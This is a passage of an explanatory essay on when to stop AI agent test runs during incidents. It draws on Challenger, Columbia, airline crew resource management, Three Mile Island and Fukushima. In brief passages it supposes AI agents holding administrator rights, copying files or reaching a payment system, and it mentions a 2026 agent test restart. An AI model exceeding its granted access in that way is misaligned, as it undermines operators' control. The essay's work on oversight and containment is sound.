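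Stopping can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's July rebuild, for example, erased the agents' message board. This loss matters most when the emergency is real, so it mainly reduces B. Even if the lost evidence were worth $5 million, the threshold in the example would rise only from 1% to 1.3%, and the team should still stop. The risk of losing evidence therefore seldom justifies leaving agents running, but it does justify copying the machine's memory first if that takes only a few minutes.

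### When nobody can agree on the probabilities

The calculations so far use expected value, the average result of a choice weighted by how likely each outcome is. This gives the best answer if the figures are roughly right. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Mengesha argues that planning around a forecast then leads either to deadlock over which forecast to use or to overconfidence in the one chosen.

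The alternative is robust decision-making, in which planners test each option against hundreds of plausible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most. The table below applies this method on a very small scale, using the three probabilities from above. It shows the average extra cost per alert compared with making the right choice immediately. The last column assumes that a one-hour check is conclusive and that, if the emergency is real, $1 million of harm gets past the block during that hour.

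| Chance of a real emergency | Let it run | Stop now | Block the network and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $38,000 | $200,000 | $22,000 |
| 4.3% | $860,000 | $190,000 | $62,000 |
| 92% | $18.5 million | $15,000 | $920,000 |

Blocking and checking has the lowest average cost in the first two rows. But a team that has no idea which row applies might reasonably prefer to stop the run, because stopping never costs more than about $200,000. Letting the run continue is never the cheapest option and might be disastrous.

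Robust decision-making still requires judgements about probability, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Stopping will nearly always look best if planners include a catastrophe, however unlikely, but leaving it out treats its probability as zero. The method's main advantage is that people who disagree about the odds can sometimes still agree on what to do.

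No team can work through hundreds of possible futures during an incident, so planners have to do it beforehand and turn the results into rules. Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file "if-then" plans with a public registry, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans. Mengesha expects companies to resist the proposal because preset triggers limit their managers' discretion.

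### Who has to prove what

An organisation can set a sensible threshold for acting and still apply a very different one by making the wrong people prove their case. NASA did this before losing two space shuttles.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA about the next morning's launch of Challenger. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). The engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints between the booster segments would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous launch.

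According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA officials asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concerns, and he said he had no data to do so. He could point to the January 1985 launch, where far more soot had leaked past the seals than on other flights, but somebody replied that soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, though he also said he wouldn't launch against it. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, reportedly objected that NASA wouldn't be able to launch until April.

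Thiokol's managers then withdrew for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior, asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke up shortly after launch the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He didn't notice the change until days later. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail even on Challenger's last flight.

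If a launch has, say, a 30% chance of disaster, nobody can prove that it is safe or that it is dangerous, so whichever side has to supply the proof will lose the argument. Requiring proof of danger means delaying only when disaster is almost certain. That threshold makes sense only if a delay is about as bad as losing a crew, which nobody has decided.

NASA officials told the commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, and the soot on the warm launch was a fair objection to blaming the cold. But the engineers mainly argued that nobody knew how the seals would behave below 53°F, and poor data made that argument stronger. Mulloy's remark about April also suggests that he was weighing the effects of a permanent temperature limit, but NASA could have waited for a warmer day without agreeing to one.

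The testimony should be treated with some caution, because Lund and Boisjoly gave it after the disaster, when they had reason to stress the pressure they had been under, and because Mason said the NASA officials' remarks hadn't made much difference to him.

The same thing happened in January 2003, after a large piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted the military to take images of the wing in orbit, and staff made three separate requests. On the seventh day of the flight, a NASA manager asked the military to prepare to take the images, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked who had a "requirement" for the images and found nobody who would claim one, but she never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike.

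The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that managers had required the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous. A contractor's manager had told the engineers that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". The engineers couldn't show such a need without knowing how bad the damage was, which they needed the images to find out. Columbia broke up during its return on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

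According to notes that CAIB obtained, Ham said that even if the images showed something, "we couldn't do anything about it". Nobody had checked whether that was true. If it had been, the argument would have been sound, because information that can't change a decision has no value. NASA later found that it might have been able to launch another shuttle, Atlantis, in time to rescue the crew if managers had known of catastrophic damage before the seventh day. That plan needed almost everything to go right, and it would have exposed Atlantis to the same risk from foam. The cancelled images might also have come too late, although the first request came on the second day. Still, taking them would have required little more than interrupting some experiments.

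Much like the Challenger launch, an AI test that is already running goes ahead unless somebody makes a case for stopping it. A company could reverse this default by pausing a run automatically after certain alerts and resuming it only when the person in charge of the test has shown that the barriers still hold. Airlines do something similar when they tell pilots to abandon a landing that doesn't meet preset criteria.

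Demanding complete proof of safety would also be a mistake, because nobody could provide it and the company would never run another test. The action threshold is a more reasonable standard. In the example, the person in charge would need evidence that lowers the probability of an emergency from 4.3% to below 1%. That evidence would have to be at least 4.5 times as likely to appear in a harmless run as in a real emergency, such as a record showing that an engineer's own network scan set off the alert.

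## What does aviation teach about deciding as a crew?

The engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia had to persuade managers in another organisation or higher up in their own. In an airliner, a crew member with doubts may be sitting next to the captain, but even then the doubts haven't always changed the captain's decision. Two accidents in the late 1970s led airlines to adopt crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to communicate, share the work and speak up.

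### Tenerife, 1977

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in low cloud on the only runway at Tenerife in the Canary Islands. A KLM aircraft had begun its take-off while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing towards it. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's accident summary, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, includes the cockpit transcript. About a minute before the collision, the KLM copilot pointed out that they had no air traffic clearance, and the captain told him to ask for it. The tower replied with the route to fly after take-off, which is not permission to take off. The captain opened the throttles while the copilot was still reading the route back.

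The copilot had corrected the captain once but didn't do it again. The copilot ended his radio message with words like "we're now at take-off". The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, and told KLM to stand by. At the same moment the Pan Am crew said they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions partly drowned each other out in the KLM cockpit.

The KLM flight engineer then heard the Pan Am crew say they would report when they were clear of the runway. "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" he asked. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes", nobody objected further, and the two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

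Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation (1978), in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash*, placed the main responsibility on the captain but described the pressures on him. Visibility was getting worse, and strict Dutch limits on working hours meant that a long delay might force him to interrupt the flight. The investigators suggested that his great prestige made it hard for the copilot and engineer to imagine him making such a mistake, but they couldn't interview the crew because all three men had died. By the time the engineer spoke, the aircraft had been accelerating for more than 20 seconds, and even a shouted order to stop might have come too late. The copilot had a better chance to stop the takeoff earlier, when the captain released the brakes.

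### Portland, 1978

The crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had much more time. On December 28, 1978, their DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the landing gear came down with a thump and the cockpit lights did not show that it had locked. The captain circled near the airport while the crew investigated and prepared the cabin for a rough landing. An hour later the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles short of the airport, killing ten of the 189 people aboard.

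*United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows how predictable the fuel shortage was. The aircraft began circling at about 17:12 with 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for just over an hour. At about 17:49 it had 5,000 pounds left. The captain planned to land at 18:05 with 4,000 pounds, but the aircraft would burn about 3,500 pounds by then, leaving only about 1,500.

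The crew had little reason to keep waiting. Mechanical indicators on the wings showed that the main gear was down, the manual allowed a landing on that evidence, and the airline's maintenance staff had nothing to add. But the captain hadn't given the cabin crew a deadline, and told the company he wouldn't hurry them.

The first officer asked about the fuel repeatedly, and the flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would "really run us low". The engineer later reported about 3,000 pounds of fuel, and the captain replied with an instruction for the landing. When the first officer said they were about to lose an engine, the captain asked why.

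Nobody told the captain how many minutes of fuel they had left. At the rate they were burning it, 3,000 pounds would last less than 14 minutes, and a time would have been much harder to ignore than a quantity. The NTSB couldn't tell whether the other two crew members had failed to understand the danger or to communicate it. The difference matters because training people to speak up helps only if they recognize the danger. The investigators also noted that apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel. They recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and teaching everyone else to be assertive.

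### What the simulator showed

A NASA experiment had already suggested that crews differed in more than flying skill. In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (Smith, 1979), the doctor and pilot H. Patrick Ruffell Smith had airline crews fly a complete trip in a Boeing 747 simulator. The first leg, from Washington to New York, was fairly routine. On the second, towards London, an engine problem forced each crew to shut the engine down and decide where to land, while other faults added to their workload.

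Crews made more errors on average when the workload was higher, but the number varied greatly from crew to crew. A rise in heart rate didn't predict the increase in errors. How quickly crews made decisions, and in what order, seemed to depend on how well the captain used the people and equipment available. The study only observed crews, which differed in many ways, so it couldn't show that teaching captains to manage better would reduce errors. Airlines still tried such training. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United introduced a programme in 1981.

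### How a crew divides the work

CRM training varies between airlines, but most of it teaches the same few habits. One pilot flies the aircraft and does little else, while the other monitors the instruments, handles the radio and works through checklists. If the captain wants to concentrate on a fault, the first officer usually takes over the flying. The three people in the Portland crew had an hour, but all of them became absorbed in the landing.

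The captain also states the plan aloud, including what would make the crew abandon it, so that the others can check events against the plan. A first officer who has heard "we land by 18:05 whatever the cabin is doing" can point out that it is 18:06, which takes less courage than questioning the captain's judgement.

Many airlines teach junior crew to challenge a captain in steps. Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed a sequence called PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency). The junior pilot asks a question, states the danger, says that the captain must change course, and finally takes over. The KLM engineer only reached the first step. In an AI incident, an engineer might ask what the agents can access, warn that they have administrator rights, insist that the run stop until somebody has checked, and finally stop it themselves. The engineer can take the last step only if the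 company has given them the authority and the means to stop the run.

The wording of a correction also matters. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu, who studied cockpit communication for NASA, asked pilots to rate different ways of correcting a colleague. The pilots preferred statements such as "we need to turn left" to blunt commands. Such statements make the needed action clear without accusing anyone.

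Decision aids make a crew stop and review. FORDEC, which came out of German aviation research in the 1990s, stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. T-DODAR, common at British airlines, stands for time, diagnose, options, decide, assign and review. The time step would have helped most at Portland, because the crew have to work out how long they have and only then start on the fault. In the review step, they go back and check whether the facts have changed.

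These aids involve comparing options, so they suit the unfamiliar, less urgent problems for which Klein recommends that approach. Wen-Chin Li and Don Harris tested a short course in decision aids on military pilots in Taiwan and found that it improved their assessments of the situation and the risks but made them slower. An extra half minute is worth spending on a better decision about restarting a test, but it may be too long when an agent is copying files.

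### Two crews and too many messages

On November 4, 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32 blew apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Debris cut through the wing of the Airbus A380 and damaged so many systems that dozens of warnings appeared. The crew spent about 50 minutes on the resulting checklists, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report.

The captain, Richard de Crespigny, kept flying while the first officer worked through the messages. In his book *QF32*, he recalls that he couldn't keep track of everything that had failed, so he asked what still worked instead. That list was much shorter, and it was enough to plan a landing. Two additional captains who happened to be on the flight deck calculated that the aircraft could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare.

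After the plane landed, fuel was leaking near hot brakes and one engine wouldn't shut down. An emergency evacuation would have sent more than 400 passengers down slides towards the fuel and the running engine, so the crew kept them aboard until firefighters had covered the fuel with foam. Everyone then left by the stairs, unhurt.

Air France Flight 447 had a much smaller fault. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic while the captain was resting. The autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots had unreliable speed readings for less than a minute. According to the 2012 report by the BEA, France's accident investigators, the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly held it up. The aircraft hit the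 sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as though the right action had caused the problem. The captain returned after about a minute and a half and got no clear account of what had happened. The crew never settled on any explanation, so this wasn't fixation.

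The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known nose angle and engine power. This would have kept the aircraft flying steadily while the pilots worked out what was wrong, but nobody called for the procedure.

The two flights were too different to conclude that one crew had good CRM and the other didn't. The Qantas crew had five pilots, daylight and well over an hour, and their aircraft remained controllable. The Air France copilots had a few minutes at night, with a warning that misled them. The comparison still supports asking what works before asking what failed. A response team facing hundreds of alerts could start by listing the barriers it has confirmed are intact, then treat the state of everything else as unknown.

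### Carrying on with the plan

A crew can also understand the situation fairly well but keep going when it should stop. Orasanu and her colleagues called this plan-continuation error. They re-examined 37 airline accidents in which the NTSB had blamed the crew, and found that about three-quarters of the crews' tactical decision errors were plan-continuation errors. A typical crew continued an approach into worsening weather or a take-off despite a sign of trouble.

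Orasanu attributes crews' decisions to continue more to how the evidence arrives than to stubbornness. Conditions usually deteriorate gradually, so there is no single moment when the crew has to make a new decision. The cues are ambiguous, and the crew may have continued in similar conditions many times without harm. Continuing also serves goals that everyone approves of, such as arriving on time. As at NASA, whoever wants to stop has to supply the reason.

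Accident files contain only the flights that went wrong, so they can't show how often crews continue safely. Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped fill this gap by comparing radar records of storms and flights near Dallas in the late 1990s. They found that about two-thirds of the arriving aircraft that met a thunderstorm flew through it. Pilots were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, running late or following another aircraft. Nearly all landed safely, and repeated safe landings make a risky habit feel normal.

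OpenAI's restart on July 7, 2026, has some of the same features. The company had a test programme to finish, and the repaired server gave it a respectable reason to continue. Nothing published shows that anyone was asked to justify the programme from scratch, as they might have been for a new proposal.

### A decision made in advance

Airlines use the stabilised-approach rule to try to prevent plan-continuation error on landing. By a set height, usually 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft must be on the correct path, at the right speed, descending no faster than about 1,000 feet a minute and ready to land. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Airline staff set these criteria in advance, when they have time to think, so the crew doesn't have to make the hard decision in a busy cockpit.

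Most crews land even when their approach breaks the limits for a stable one. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that researches aviation safety, reported in 2017 that about 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable, and that crews abandoned the landing (a go-around) in only about 3% of those. In 1,000 approaches, 35 to 40 would be unstable, and about one of those would end in a go-around.

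The foundation's surveys of pilots suggest several reasons. Pilots who continued had talked less with each other about the approach and saw less risk in it. Many thought the criteria were stricter than safety required, and they didn't expect managers to object if they landed. Going around has its own dangers. About one in ten of the go-around reports the foundation examined described a potentially hazardous outcome, such as running low on fuel, though people are more likely to report an eventful go-around than a routine one.

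The foundation wanted airlines to enforce the rule but also to make it more believable. It suggested treating the higher checkpoints as warnings and setting the absolute limit at about 300 feet. That seems sensible, since people who break a rule 97% of the time are still making the decision themselves.

AI companies should expect the same erosion if they write rules for pausing a test and leave tired staff to apply them. Even with an automatic pause, a company would need to count how often staff override it. If staff override it nearly every time, either the rule is too strict or they are taking risks that managers don't know about.

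### Does the training work?

Researchers usually judge CRM training on four levels from the training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick: whether people like it, whether they learn anything, whether they behave differently and whether the organisation becomes safer. The evidence gets weaker at each successive level.

*Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, reviewed 28 published accounts of this training in aviation and other industries. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether safety had improved, as they had also concluded in 2001.

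A later analysis was more positive about the middle levels. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The two reviews needn't conflict, because an average effect can be large even when individual studies disagree. But 16 studies is a small number, and crews that behave well in front of an assessor may not do so on an ordinary flight. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) found a similar pattern in hospitals, but too little evidence to show that patients did better.

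The most direct evidence on accidents comes from the US Navy. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) drew on 51,570 survey responses from naval aviators, who mostly thought the training was useful. Smaller groups knew the material well and had favourable attitudes. But the study found no evidence that the training affected the rate of accidents between 1997 and 2007. One earlier naval study had reported fewer accidents caused by aircrew error, while another had found no effect.

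This doesn't show that CRM is useless. The Navy had introduced it in the late 1980s, so any large initial benefit would have come before the period studied. Every naval aviator receives the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Accidents are also so rare that chance can hide a real effect or look like one. If an airline averages two accidents a decade and introduces training that does nothing, it still has about a 41% chance of having one or none in the next decade.

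O'Connor and colleagues also cite evidence that favourable attitudes fade over time, even among people who take refresher courses. CRM probably changes how crews work together, at least for a while, but its effect on accidents is plausible rather than proven. An AI company can reasonably copy the habits, which take little effort, but it shouldn't count a day's course as a safeguard.

### What an AI response team lacks

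Two airline pilots who have never met can fly together safely because each knows the other's job, but familiarity still helps. In a 1986 NASA simulator study by Clayton Foushee and colleagues, crews tired from several days of flying made fewer serious errors than rested crews, apparently because the tired crews were used to working together. The NTSB later found that nearly three-quarters of the crew-related accidents for which it had data happened on the crew's first day together.

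An AI response team has neither advantage if its members are whoever is on call from security, research and legal departments that use different words for the same thing. It can still assign roles without waiting for an industry standard. While others look for the cause, one person should only track what the agents can still reach and how long the team has, and report it as a consequence ("they could be into the payment system in 20 minutes"). The commander should stay out of the logs because it is hard to run the response and study a fault at the same time, which is also why a captain hands over the controls before studying one.

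Licensing is harder to copy. An airline pilot needs a qualification for each type of aircraft and has to pass regular checks, typically in a simulator every six months. No comparable licence exists for commanding an AI incident, and it isn't obvious what such a licence would certify. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, while an AI company may replace its main model several times in six months. It could make more sense to license the skills that change slowly, such as running a team, cutting off access and preserving evidence.

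Simulators let pilots practise engine failures that most of them will never meet in the air, and give them immediate feedback. AI companies could build exercises from transcripts of real incidents, but they don't know how the next model will misbehave as well as engineers know how an aircraft flies on one engine. Even in aviation, training can leave out an emergency that crews later face. The BEA found that the Air France copilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

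## What does nuclear power teach about acting without a diagnosis?

The Air France copilots had a procedure that would have kept their aircraft flying while they worked out what was wrong. Reactor operators mostly had no such procedure until after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The crew there did much of what its training called for, and those actions helped wreck the reactor.

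### Three Mile Island, 1979

Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps at the Three Mile Island plant stopped sending water to the steam generators of its second reactor. In this type of plant, water carries heat from the reactor core to the steam generators under high pressure, which keeps it from boiling. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat, so the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel kept giving off heat. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

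A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

The operators had no gauge for the water in the reactor itself, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank with a cushion of steam at the top that controls the pressure. Normally a high level there means plenty of water throughout the system. But the open valve was at the top of this tank, and within six minutes the water around the core began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the reactor was emptying.

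Emergency pumps had started automatically two minutes into the accident, adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut one pump off and cut the other to less than a tenth of that flow. He had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because this makes the pressure hard to control and could damage the system. He later testified that the rising level made him think the pumps were adding too much water.

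There were several other signs that the valve was open. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the drain pipe below the valve meant that it was open, and the pipe reached 285°F (141°C). But a valve leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. Water collected in the basement of the reactor building. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam, and the operators turned them off to protect them. Each sign had an innocent explanation, as in the "everything is O.K." form of fixation.

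The operators also had too much to look at. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. Eight minutes in, the crew found and opened two closed valves that were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators. Fixing this fault made little difference to the outcome and distracted the crew from the fault that mattered.

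Help probably came from someone who hadn't spent the night in the control room. During a conference call at about 6 a.m., Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, asked whether the block valve, a backup that could stop the leak, was shut. Someone went to look and reported that it was, though the operators actually shut it at 6:22. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested shutting it, but also that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to try. It is therefore unclear how much credit belongs to people who had not been there all night.

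Closing the valve didn't correct the crew's assessment either. Nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour, and by then as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

Frederick and his colleagues weren't unusually careless. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and that crew turned off its emergency pumps too. The shift supervisor there recalls in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that "we were told to do it that way". He has an obvious interest in defending operators, but two crews made the same mistake for the same reason, so their training is the most likely cause.

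### Procedures that protect functions

Most emergency procedures at the time were event-based, with one for a broken pipe, another for a lost pump and so on. Operators had to diagnose the event before they could choose a procedure, so a crew that misdiagnosed it could choose the wrong procedure and still follow every step correctly.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pushed plants towards symptom-based procedures, which start from the readings. The aim, set out in the NRC's *Task HF4*, was for operators to be able to control an upset without first diagnosing what had started it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly wanted operators to be able to act without spending time on a diagnosis or relying on memorised responses.

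*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), written for a plant in Alabama, shows how this works. The operators protect six critical safety functions, in this order:

| Rank | Function | What the operators have to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The nuclear chain reaction has stopped |
| 2 | Core cooling | Enough water reaches the fuel |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can carry the heat away |
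| 4 | Integrity | Cold and pressure don't crack the reactor vessel |
| 5 | Containment | The building around the reactor holds |
| 6 | Inventory | The amount of cooling water is in the normal range |

Three barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the fuel and its metal casing, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. Westinghouse, whose guidelines Farley follows, ranked the functions by the barrier each one protects, starting with the barrier closest to the core. The pressuriser level that the Three Mile Island crew worked hard to control comes under inventory, the last function on the list.

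The operators check each function with a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about readings that ends in a colour. Red means that the function is in jeopardy and somebody must act immediately. Orange calls for prompt action, yellow leaves it to the operators whether to act, and green means that all is well. The tree for core cooling has three questions:

1. **Is the water leaving the core below 1,200°F (649°C)?** If at least five sensors read higher, the result is red. Requiring five prevents one or two broken sensors from causing a false alarm.
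2. **Is the water at least 23°F (13°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure?** If so, the result is green. The required margin is much larger if conditions in the containment building could distort the readings.
3. **Is the temperature below 700°F (371°C)?** If so, the result is yellow. If not, it is orange.

Each result other than green comes with the number of a procedure for restoring the function. None of the questions are about the cause. At Three Mile Island, the answer to the second question would have become "no" within six minutes, and the Farley guidance in that case is to keep the emergency water flowing. Frederick could have followed it and left the pumps on even if he was quite wrong about the valve.

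When several functions are in trouble, operators deal with all the reds first, in the order of the list, then the oranges and then the yellows. A red for containment therefore comes before an orange for core cooling, even though core cooling is higher on the list.

After a shutdown, Farley's operators check that the automatic systems are working, and they still try to diagnose the event. If they succeed, they follow a recovery procedure written for that event while they keep checking the six trees. They abandon it as soon as a tree shows red. If a tree shows orange, they finish checking the others before abandoning it, in case a more important function is in worse shape. The trees therefore limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis.

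The new approach met some early scepticism. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* accepts that it could work in theory, but raises the concern that a few functions or symptoms might look alike in very different accidents.

### An adviser and a rule

The NRC's *Task I.A* records that the agency also required plants to have a shift technical advisor, a person with engineering training who helps the crew assess an accident but doesn't work the controls. The advisor was meant to notice things like a pressure and water level that didn't fit together while everybody else was busy with pumps and valves. In 1985 the NRC let plants combine the post with that of a senior operator. This saves a salary, but an advisor who is also directing the crew is less likely to see the problem afresh.

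Operators also learn a rule called conservative decision-making: if they aren't sure what state the plant is in, they should put it into a known safe condition, and they shouldn't hesitate to shut down the reactor. The American industry's 2012 description of a healthy safety culture puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to stop. This agrees with the earlier calculation that stopping can be right even when an alarm is probably false.

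The rule "be conservative" is useful only to people who know which function matters most. The crew at Three Mile Island thought they were being careful when they cut the flow of water and turned off the shaking pumps, but they were protecting equipment and pressure control while endangering the fuel.

### When the procedure isn't enough

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested whether the procedures were complete enough that operators needed only to read them carefully. They filmed crews from two plants in training simulators. Up to 11 crews from each plant faced two kinds of emergency, for a total of 38 cases. In one kind, reactor water leaked into a neighbouring system. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply while a relief valve was leaking.

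Every scenario included something the procedures didn't fully cover. The researchers identified six kinds of gap. One procedure, for example, required the crew to find and isolate a leak but didn't include instructions for doing so. In another scenario, the crew couldn't always reach the relevant procedure by following the instructions in the one they were using. Crews who restored the water supply to the steam generators then had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the water off again. Most crews noticed and skipped those steps.

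Most crews coped well, but in each scenario at least one crew, or about 10%, had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Crews did worse when they had to use discretion. A note in one procedure allowed them to start an emergency system if conditions "degraded". Most crews didn't realise that the decision was theirs, and the majority waited until conditions were bad enough to meet a more explicit criterion.

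The study by Roth and colleagues shows that crews can follow a procedure while thinking about whether it is working. The researchers chose scenarios that would be hard to handle just by following procedures, so the study can't show how often real emergencies are hard in this way.

A later study at the Halden research simulator in Norway altered the instrument readings. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 14 licensed crews. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, the attempt to predict how often operators will fail. The crews faced two emergencies, a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of water to the steam generators, each in an easier and a harder version.

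| Task | Failures with good readings | Failures with missing or misleading readings |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Order a backup valve closed within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The task in the last row is close to a repeat of Three Mile Island, with a relief valve that had stayed partly open. All the crews in the half whose indicator correctly read "open" ordered the backup valve closed in time, but none did in the half whose indicator wrongly read "closed". This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, because the harder versions of the other tasks included further faults.

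In the middle row, the procedure called for emergency cooling once the water in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the gauges had stuck just above 12% while the true level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the instruction literally would never have started the cooling. All seven crews that missed the deadline started it within 25 minutes of the steam generators running dry, which means they eventually stopped believing the gauges.

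The researchers set stricter deadlines than is normal in a safety analysis, and the crews were smaller than usual and used unfamiliar screens, so the failure rates are much higher than real plants should expect. The analysts who tried to predict the results still tended to underestimate how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks. A company planning for AI incidents could easily make the same mistake about its own staff.

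Liao and colleagues also saw some operators wait until conditions had worsened enough to match a procedure's exact wording, even when the operators understood its goal. Roth's crews did the same. The researchers suspect that people under stress follow procedures literally because it takes less thought.

In a smaller American study they describe, a false reading misled a status tree. One pump appeared to be supplying the steam generators, but an open valve was diverting all its water elsewhere. The tree for the heat sink accepts sufficient flow in place of sufficient water, so the plant's computer didn't show red. All four crews still realised that the water wasn't reaching the generators and started emergency cooling in time. They did much worse when an unrelated electrical failure set off a flood of alarms that hid the loss of cooling to the main pumps. None of the four stopped those pumps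 in time, though they had only a minute to do so.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

Symptom-based procedures depend on instrument readings. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the procedures for boiling water reactors, the type at Fukushima, respond to what the plant's instruments show, however unlikely the event. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake shut down the three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded the plant less than an hour later. Units 1 and 2 lost even battery power, and most of the gauges stopped working.

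Unit 1 depended on its isolation condenser, which cools steam from the reactor in a tank of water and needs no pumps. The operators had been switching it on and off by hand because it was cooling the reactor faster than the rules allowed, and it happened to be off when the wave arrived. The loss of power then made other valves in the system close automatically.

Managers in the site's emergency centre believed for hours that the condenser was working. Staff had seen some steam coming from its vent, but nobody on shift had used it before that day, so they didn't know how much steam to expect. In the early evening a few control panel lights came back, and the operators opened the valves. They soon closed one again because they feared the tank had run dry, but the managers didn't grasp what this meant. At about 9:20 p.m. a gauge that had started working again showed water above the fuel, but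 heat had distorted the reading, and the fuel was probably already melting. Shortly before midnight, the site's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, concluded from high pressure in the containment that the condenser had failed.

Like the crew at Three Mile Island, staff at the emergency centre had assumed from indirect evidence that a piece of equipment at Unit 1 was working. They were more worried about Unit 2, where they were aware that they didn't know whether the cooling was working. Had they treated every unconfirmed function as lost, they would have worried about Unit 1 as well and might have brought in fire engines sooner.

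The next decisions were harder because every option did some harm. Venting steam would keep the containment from bursting but release radioactive material. Yoshida ordered preparations just after midnight, and the pressure didn't fall until about 2:30 that afternoon. Ministers in Tokyo suspected the plant's owner, TEPCO, of stalling and formally ordered it to vent. Most of the delay seems to have had practical causes. Workers had to open valves by hand in the dark amid high radiation, and TEPCO waited for confirmation that people living nearby had left.

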